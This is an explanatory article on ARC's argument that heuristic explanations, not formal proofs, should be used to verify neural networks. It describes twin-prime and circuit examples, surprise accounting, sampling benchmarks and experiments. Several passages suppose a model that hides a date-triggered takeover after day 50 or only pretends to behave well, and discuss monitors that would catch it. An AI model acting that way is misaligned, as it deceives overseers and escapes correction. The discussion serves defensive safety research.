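# The Alignment Research Center's case for heuristic arguments over formal proofs about neural networks

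## Proofs, heuristic arguments and what ARC wants to verify

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Much of its work concerns how to establish that a large neural network will not behave dangerously. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical weights, which a training process sets automatically. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes use formal verification, which means proving, in a form a machine can check, that a program has a stated property. ARC thinks such proofs are too demanding a standard for large networks and proposes heuristic arguments instead. These are deductive arguments that a machine could also check, but they fill gaps in knowledge with default assumptions to reach a best guess, which later arguments can revise. Advocates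 of "guaranteed safe AI" disagree and still want mathematical guarantees.

### What testing on samples misses

Developers learn how a network behaves mainly by running it. They pick weights that do well on training examples and then measure performance on examples they set aside. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) argues that this method struggles with low-probability risks and unfamiliar kinds of input, and has trouble showing when a model gives an answer for an unexpected reason.

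Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a thousand random inputs all produce acceptable outputs, a tester can conclude that the failure rate is probably not much above one in a thousand. If the true rate is one in a million, the test will almost certainly find no failures, but a model that handles a billion requests will fail about a thousand times. That might be acceptable for a spelling checker, but not for a model whose failure could be catastrophic even once.

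Enough extra samples would eventually catch that failure, but they would not catch one that depends on circumstances the test never includes. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, described an example to Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. In it, an AI system checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over from then on. If training covers only the first forty days, no amount of training data will contain the bad behaviour. But the date check runs inside the network on each of those days, so someone who understood the network's internals could find it before day 50.

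### ARC's position since 2022

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after leading alignment research at the AI company OpenAI. In the 2022 paper, he and his coauthors called formal verification "an incredibly demanding standard" and said it was unclear whether anyone should expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. They hoped heuristic arguments might be easier to find.

ARC's doubt had become a settled view by June 2024, when Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal". He argued that a proof must put a worst-case bound on every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that are incidental to the behaviour in question. ARC had supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others who proved lower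 bounds on the accuracy of a small trained network, and Hilton treated that work as a starting point for a less strict approach. The post also calls a heuristic argument a "heuristic explanation", a term that emphasises explaining why a network behaves as it does.

Christiano had left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which training does automatically. He puts the chance of the second at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching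 its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He therefore presents the agenda as a backup plan, worth having in case more conventional alignment methods stop working. Christiano has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

ARC's vocabulary has shifted again, and its researchers now talk mostly about "mechanistic" explanations and estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an update by one of them, says that ARC has no clear definition of the word but offers the working rule that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't be based on the assumption that they do so in general. The matching sampling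 principle, a conjecture that now guides much of the work, is that mechanistic estimates should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

### Verifiers and estimators

The 2022 paper defines a heuristic argument by comparison with a proof. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement φ and a supposed proof π, and returns "true", "false" or "not shown". "Not shown" means only that π neither proves nor disproves φ, so φ could still be true or false. Evidence that falls short of a proof or disproof does not change this answer, however much of it there is.

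A heuristic estimator takes the statement φ and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a probability that φ is true. It returns a best guess even when the set of arguments is empty. It accepts several arguments because one may not be conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to think φ is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine the two. The definition extends to quantities, such as the average output of a circuit or how often a model fails, for which the estimator returns its best estimate of the number.

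The paper includes a deliberately bad estimator to show that an easily produced estimate may be worthless. This estimator accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint. For example, A and B might be two complicated quantities, each equal to 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator assigns ½ to each. These estimates sum to 2, but the products must sum to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0. A sensible estimator would assign ¼ to each.

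Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that a good estimator should meet. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, it should take account of ordinary proofs when someone supplies them, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator that met all six, so the paper poses an open problem. ARC's objection to proofs therefore relied partly on a replacement that, in 2022, did not yet exist in a satisfactory general form.

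### Counting twin primes

The paper's main illustration comes from number theory, where mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally. The problem is to find how many twin prime pairs, which are pairs of primes (x, x+2) such as 11 and 13, have x no greater than N.

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes x for which x+2 is also prime. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same holds for x+2. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, because it depends on how the two events are related. The estimator applies the presumption of independence, which treats two events as unrelated until someone points out a reason to relate them. It multiplies the two probabilities to get 1/ln²N, so the expected number of pairs below N is about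 N/ln²N, which grows without limit as N grows. If the estimator also treats the different pairs as independent of one another, it gives the conjecture a probability of 1.

Further arguments refine the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x+2, which makes x+2 twice as likely to be prime as a random number and so doubles the estimate. Divisibility by larger primes lowers it. If x and x+2 were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, but the true figure is ⅓, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. The same calculation for 5 cuts it by a sixteenth, and the cuts shrink quickly for larger primes. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%, to roughly 1.32 N/ln²N, which appears to agree with the counts.

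Proof has taken far more work. In 2013 Zhang Yitang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Others brought the figure down to 246, where it stayed for over a decade. Then it fell three times in a week, and on 4 September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 had proved a bound of 186 (*张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录*, 2026). The twin prime conjecture needs a bound of 2. A few lines of heuristic reasoning address the gap of 2 directly and estimate how common the pairs are, but they lack the finality of the proof for 186.

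### Why the estimates stay open to revision

The same reasoning gives a badly wrong answer for neighbouring numbers, x and x+1. If each is prime with probability about 1/ln N and the two are independent, there should be N/ln²N pairs, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only pair of neighbouring primes is 2 and 3.

The reasoning followed its own rules but went wrong because it did not yet take into account that the two events were related. Once that relation is included, the original estimate no longer holds. Arguments of this kind are defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn their conclusions.

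A heuristic probability therefore doesn't account for the possibility that someone has overlooked relevant structure. The simple method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Its probabilities allow for finding none or several, but not for an overlooked relation such as "one of these is always even", which is how an estimator can assign probability 1 to a falsehood. If a heuristic argument put the chance of some AI failure at one in a trillion, a reader would still need to know how hard anyone had looked for structure that would change the figure. Hilton says confidence should come from having searched thoroughly.

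The overlooked relation can be much harder to spot than evenness. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 3, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, but very sparse ones, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none. The estimator gives that result about a 5% chance, so it is only weak evidence against the prediction. The prediction fails because of an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimated probability that a solution exists then drops from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider such a drastic reversal unusual, and note that mathematicians found this one centuries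 before anyone proved the full theorem.

The method also applies to computations. The paper proposes testing it on Boolean circuits, which are fixed sequences of simple logical operations on 0s and 1s. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The simplest method works through the circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. One small example has three inputs and feeds two AND gates into a final gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. The method estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and the whole circuit with probability 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two AND gates share an input and so tend to agree. Taking the shared input into account ought to correct the estimate, much as taking evenness into account corrects the count of neighbouring primes.

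### Where heuristic arguments fit

The 2022 paper ends by placing three ways of analysing a network in a small table.

| | Conclusion is final | Conclusion is open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can check it | Formal proof | Heuristic argument, once formalised |
| A person can understand it | — | Interpretability |

Interpretability researchers try to work out, in terms a person can follow, what the parts of a network are doing. Their work already relies on the presumption of independence. Hilton gives the example of researchers who studied the connections from one curve-detecting neuron to a later one in an image-recognition network, and took those connections to explain the later neuron's behaviour. To prove this, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the first one's signal. In practice people assume that no such neuron exists unless someone points to one, and Hilton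 thinks that is reasonable. The 2022 paper sees interpretability's dependence on human understanding as its weakness, since nobody knows whether every network works in a way that people can understand. A formal heuristic argument would keep the provisional reasoning, but a machine could check it.

ARC wants to use heuristic arguments to estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs that are too rare, or too dependent on unfamiliar inputs, to turn up in testing. It also wants to use them to notice when a model's answer has an unusual cause. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it expects someone to tamper with the camera, not because it expects a smiling person in the room.

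Xu's reply to Filan's day-50 case shows how the second idea might work. Any argument for why the system behaved well in training would have to include the step "the check that the date is before day 50 always passes". On day 50 the check fails, the explanation no longer applies, and a monitor can raise an alarm without predicting what the system will do. Filan and Xu both acknowledged that harmless new inputs can look the same. For example, 1 January 2024 is also an unfamiliar date for a model trained entirely before 2024. ARC calls this project mechanistic anomaly detection, and according to *A Mike's-Eye View* nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

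## ARC's theoretical argument against requiring proof

### Why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

A trained network contains many small interactions that have nothing to do with how it does its job. One neuron may slightly affect another only because nothing in training pushed the weight between them to zero. In a 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center, Hilton argues that these incidental interactions are the basic problem with proofs about large networks. An account of the network's main mechanism leaves them as error terms, and a proof must bound each one in the worst case.

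As a made-up example of how those limits add up, suppose a network's main mechanism favours the right answer by 10 points, and each of 10,000 stray interactions shifts the score by 0.01 in one direction or the other. If they all pushed the same way, they would shift it by 100 points, so a proof that bounds each one separately cannot rule out a wrong answer. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 1 point. A heuristic argument can use the 1-point estimate until someone points out a reason for the interactions to push the same way.

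A prover can get a tighter bound by working out how the interactions combine, but this makes the proof longer. The longest proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives an exact answer. That works for a tiny network, but a language model that reads a hundred word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs. The shortest proof just states that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is true but useless. Gross and colleagues found proofs between these extremes for their small network, and the best available bound got looser as the proofs got shorter.

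Hilton's pair of curve detectors shows the same difficulty in a real network. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects the early detector to the late one, and a researcher can read the early detector's contribution from those weights. But the grid doesn't cover the other neurons in the earlier layer. A proof that none of them cancels the signal has to account for every neuron that feeds the late detector, even though the explanation concerns only the two detectors.

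### Proving that structure is absent

Ruling out a cancelling neuron means proving that a certain kind of structure does not exist, and mathematicians have long found such proofs hard. One of Hilton's examples is the conjecture that π is normal, meaning that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion and every block of digits is as common as chance would suggest. In 2024, Hilton described a proof of this as out of reach.

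The Collatz conjecture is similar. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, you will always reach 1. A simple heuristic argument supports this. Between one odd number and the next, the rule triples once and halves twice on average, so each odd number tends to be about a quarter smaller than the last. A proof would have to show that no starting number is an exception. Hilton notes that natural generalisations of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

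Physicists use the same sort of reasoning. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Nobody can track all the collisions exactly. But if the balls' positions and velocities are unrelated, the balls spread out quickly, and after twenty seconds there is about a 50% chance that most of them are on the left.

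### Hard to find, or not there to find

The complaint that proofs are too demanding could mean that nobody can find them, or that no short proof with a useful bound exists. An example in the 2022 paper helps separate these claims. It concerns SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, and whether any 256-bit input makes it output all zeros. If the outputs behave like random ones, the chance that such an input exists is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

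If such an input exists, writing it down is a very short proof, because anyone can run the function on it to check. The hard part is finding it. If no such input exists, there may be no proof much shorter than checking all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, in which case a cleverer prover would not help.

AI systems became far better at finding proofs in 2026. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, found with the company's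 Claude models. These results weaken any argument that safety proofs are hopeless because nobody could find them.

They weaken Hilton's argument less, because it concerns how long a proof must be to give a useful bound, and a better prover can't shorten the shortest proof. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof checkers. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Someone may yet find a much shorter proof, and AI may likewise find short, tight proofs about networks where ARC expects none. ARC has not shown that such proofs don't exist. It extrapolates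 from small networks and from mathematicians' experience.

Hilton's mathematical examples have held up better as open problems than the Riemann hypothesis did. In late October 2026, ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on open problems, still listed the full Collatz conjecture as open. It also had a Lean-checked proof of a partial result, that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. The September record of 186 for gaps between primes did not settle the twin prime conjecture. The normality of π does not follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

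### An assumption that proof caught up with

The Riemann hypothesis is relevant to an example that Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gave earlier in 2026. The task is to estimate how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. The Liouville function λ(i) equals +1 when i has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task then becomes estimating the average of λ over the whole range.

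Sampling would pick m numbers at random and use the average of λ over them as the answer. Winer's mechanistic alternative assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its first guess is zero. Evaluating λ at m numbers adds only what those values contribute to the full average, so the estimator divides their sum by 2³⁰ rather than by m. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so even the first guess is much more accurate than a sample of 10,000 numbers, which would typically miss by about 0.01.

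Winer wrote that mathematicians had proved the first assumption, and that the second was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This slightly overstates what the hypothesis implies. It implies that the running total of λ grows about as slowly as a total of coin flips would, which is what this estimate needs, but not that the values at neighbouring numbers are unrelated, which is a separate conjecture. Still, anyone who used the estimate before November 2026 would have relied on a few lines of reasoning that a 17-million-line proof later supported. One such success can't show that independence assumptions are safe for networks, because training shapes networks in ways that have no counterpart in the whole numbers.

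### Scoring explanations by surprise

Without proof as the standard, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Hilton suggests surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation. The total combines how much the explanation itself assumes with how unlikely the fact still is given the explanation. These correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but a researcher can add them because both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

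Hilton demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has two halves, each combining the same eight inputs through seven gates, and a final gate that joins the halves. The arrangement looks random, but the output always seems to be TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR adds one bit, because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE then counts for log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and the total drops to 107.25 bits.

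The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the eight inputs, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At the seven later pairs of positions, the halves always match. Recording this pattern takes 15 bits. It makes corresponding signals in the two halves always disagree at the inputs, and this negative correlation halves after each layer because the AND and OR gates still look random. By the final gate the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The total barely changes, to 107.17 bits.

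The next observation is that one half has an OR gate wherever the other has an AND gate. This takes seven more bits and is enough to settle the question. By De Morgan's laws, swapping ANDs with ORs and negating the inputs makes a circuit give the opposite output. One half is therefore always TRUE when the other is FALSE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Bits it assumes | Bits left unexplained | Total |
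|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of the above and pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, and is much shorter than a check of all 256 inputs. The partial explanations prove nothing about the circuit, but they still get a score. These scores matter to ARC because it hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train networks. Gradient descent requires a measure of whether an explanation is improving. The scoring also handles networks that memorise facts, since a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation if nothing else has a lower total.

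The numbers depend on the choice of default. Spotting the OR gate takes one bit only because Hilton treats AND and OR as equally likely beforehand. He can easily justify that assumption for a circuit he designed himself, and he also knows that there is probably no further pattern to find. Researchers have neither advantage with a large trained network, and Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC still had no good general way to encode structure.

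### What giving up proof costs

A valid proof is valid no matter who supplies it, but a correct heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues show this with a sum A + B + C in which each term is either +1 or −1. With no information about the terms, the best estimate is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct and relevant argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

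That happened by chance, but someone could also do it on purpose. If there are a hundred such terms, half of them +1 and half −1, the sum is 0. Someone who knows them all could prove the values of only the fifty positive ones and push the estimate to 50 without saying anything false. In its 2022 paper, ARC accepts that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. This is a real danger in AI safety, because an automated process could do the searching, or the developer could be training a model to minimize its estimated risk.

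Christiano and colleagues want an estimator whose output misleading arguments can't change when an informal argument is already very well established. For example, any large change to the estimated density of twin primes would be a major discovery, so an estimator that has the standard argument should keep that figure whatever else someone adds to mislead it. In 2022 they had no estimator that could do this broadly, or that met all six of their basic conditions. Their candidate for arithmetic circuits let the user choose which correlations to track, and when they applied it to Boolean circuits, it often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

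ARC has since changed the problem more than solved it. Hilton has said that ARC probably spent too much effort on such conditions. Christiano now describes a family of estimators that become more accurate as they use more computation and should work on random networks without any arguments. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes to learn, during training, a single explanation consisting of about a trillion numbers that will help answer typical questions about the network. A single general explanation leaves less room to pick arguments that favour one conclusion. But Winer's outline of the plan still lists an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure among the things to build.

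### Whether everything has an explanation

Assuming independence by default is reasonable only if there is an explanation whenever the assumption fails. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a phrase that Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Winer's example is a random reversible circuit, which rearranges the possible strings of N bits. There are (2ᴺ)! ways to rearrange them, so a random rearrangement leaves every string in place with probability 1/(2ᴺ)!. For three bits, that is 1 in 40,320. If a large circuit left every string in place, ARC would expect to find a reason in its gates, such as a second half that undoes the first.

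Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC, objected that ARC was building too much on independence assumptions. These assumptions are useful in statistics, but he saw no evidence that a theory of them would generalise proof or improve on the more informal explanations that interpretability researchers give. He compared ARC's confidence to Stephen Wolfram's belief that simple grid-based programs called cellular automata underlie all of physics.

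Hilton was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, partly because an advanced AI may use concepts that people have no words for. He thought surprise accounting was a promising guide to what such a notion should look like. But he conceded that independence assumptions were only a reasonable best guess and that ARC should not be too attached to them.

Vaintrob later withdrew the broadest form of the objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because he came to think that a full account of why circuits behave surprisingly would need both logic and statistics. For example, one circuit might always output 0 because part of it looks for violations of the Riemann hypothesis and none exist, while another might do so because its gates make a 1 extremely unlikely. He still expects the principle to fail in its most general form, since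 some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted the agenda would work, raised a different concern. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that nothing inside the network explains, so ARC has to accept some facts without explanation. But if it accepts too many, "the model behaves well whenever we test it" becomes one of them, and the explanation fails to reveal a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi also worried that a search for the best explanation could waste effort finding connections the model hasn't made. For example, the search could end up rediscovering gravity because the model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but hasn't connected the two.

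In 2026 Christiano answered with a more ambitious position than the one Matolcsi had criticised. ARC had once been prepared to treat some computational facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and the method should prefer simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not accept it as a basic fact about the world. ARC also no longer plans to ration its effort among the things worth explaining, because unstructured details can be left until an estimator uses more computation on them.

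This is a clearer answer to Matolcsi's worry, but no experiment supports it yet. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC would have to explain networks in purely computational settings before it could test whether the method separates facts about data from facts about the model.

### What ARC is betting on

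The no-coincidence principle corresponds to the first of ARC's two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this very likely because, in mathematics and physics, people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. Matolcsi finds the principle dubious. He pointed to the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it.

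The second bet, that an explanation is not much harder to find than the behaviour it explains, is much riskier. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and could reliably explain them by hand. Christiano hopes the same will be true of gradient descent, which finds far more complicated behaviours. Cryptography gives a specific reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's workings could be scrambled in this way, an explanation might exist but be impossible to recover from the finished network. ARC's response is to watch the whole of training and record structure as it forms.

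Matolcsi thinks the ambitious agenda has roughly zero chance of working, while Christiano gives it about 10%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that it is still worth trying because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

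## Experiments comparing proofs, heuristic estimates and sampling

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

The closest thing to a direct comparison of proofs and heuristic arguments uses small networks trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks pick the correct number 99.92% of the time.

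The team first worked out how the networks do this. A network's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and the network copies what it attends to into its answer. The team used this account to write 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a lower bound on a network's true accuracy from its weights.

Brute force means running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. The "cubic" proof relies on the fact that if a network answers correctly on lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also answer correctly on lists that mix several of those others. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. The other 100 strategies don't check every combination of three. They examine parts of the network separately and have to assume that the worst cases for each part occur together.

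| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The last two rows show that a cleverer proof can sometimes give a better guarantee with the same computation. The averaging trick splits one term into its average and its deviations from that average. This doubles the guarantee by preventing the proof from combining worst cases that could never happen together.

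One of the team's shortcuts, simplifying each of three matrices separately, made the guarantee worthless because the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The team suggested that future work might replace such worst-case assumptions with heuristic ones about the typical case. They also left larger networks and networks with more kinds of layer to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs. It treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks, because a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

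### A heuristic estimate for the same task

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies a heuristic argument to a network with the same design. The network takes ten different numbers as input, which allows about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible lists, far too many to check by brute force. Wu estimated the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the right answer.

The estimator considers each possible largest number in turn. It represents the distribution of each quantity by ten values, each the average of one tenth of the distribution. It calculates almost exactly from the weights how strongly the network attends to the largest number and to a typical other number. To find the largest number's share of the attention, it adds up the scores of the nine other numbers, assuming that those scores are independent. It then adds up four contributions to each possible answer's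 score, again assuming independence, although the last number in the list affects more than one of them. Finally, it converts the scores into probabilities and averages over the possible largest numbers.

The calculation took about three seconds and gave a soft accuracy of 99.992%, compared with a true figure of 99.990%. The proofs that needed little compute guaranteed only 70%, but the two results are not directly comparable because the lists had different lengths and the researchers measured accuracy differently.

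A network that is almost always right is an easy case for heuristic estimates. Gabriel Wu made a harder test by adding random noise to every weight in 100 copies of the network, and the estimates were then about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Overestimating is the wrong kind of error for a safety estimate, and the calculation gives no sign that it has happened. The 70% guarantee is loose, but it cannot be too high. Wu also strongly suspected that his argument would fail ARC's surprise accounting, because it used more bits than a good explanation should.

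Ordinary sampling works well here. He used it to measure the true accuracy of the noisy copies, running each one on 10,000 random lists. A heuristic estimate of such a small network is useful mainly as practice for cases where sampling fails.

### Sampling as the standard to beat

In 2025 ARC made sampling its benchmark. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle for a network M with weights θ that takes a question c and a random input x. The task is to estimate the network's average output over x for a given question. An estimator G receives the weights, the question, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, which can be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, for which three things hold at every ε:

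- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- On average over random questions, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs, and its typical error can be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. The principle averages over many questions because, with only one, the explanation could just contain the answer.

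An example shows why ARC expects this to be possible. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. But perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact percentage. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes the rest split evenly, which is only slightly better than sampling.

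Structure can help far more with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it once by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. However, it is difficult to establish that the conditions are independent.

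The principle is only that an explanation exists. In a second version, an algorithm that monitors training can also find the explanation in about the time training takes. This is close to the second of Christiano's two bets.

### Carrying statistics through the layers

ARC's main method for meeting this standard is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper. ARC has applied it mostly to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network. Each layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes each sum through a fixed function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

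Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The first layer's sums then also follow bell curves, and the estimator can calculate their variances and correlations exactly from the weights. If one of these sums has a variance of 1, then after ReLU it has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. The next layer takes weighted sums of such values, and the estimator takes the same weighted sums of their averages. It continues to the last layer without running the network on any input.

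After ReLU the values no longer follow a bell curve, because half of them are zero. The estimator describes the new distribution by its cumulants, a series of summary statistics. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, including relations among three or more neurons that pairwise correlations miss. The estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K and mostly ignores the rest, which amounts to presuming that no important higher-order relation exists. Tracking more orders generally improves the estimate in a wide network, but a layer of n neurons has about n³ third-order cumulants, and each further order multiplies the number by n.

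### Results on wide random networks

By late 2025 ARC had estimators that competed with sampling on several problems involving random objects, such as how often a random logical formula is true. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a result for neural networks. For any fixed depth, when high accuracy is required, their best method reaches the same error as sampling in less time, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions and averages over random weights.

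ARC tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, their squared error was 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling, though ARC expects the advantage to return in wider networks. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

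The result on rare events is closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold in a four-layer network, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Sampling that many inputs does worse than guessing that an event never happens once the event is rarer than about one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for events 100 times rarer, at about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

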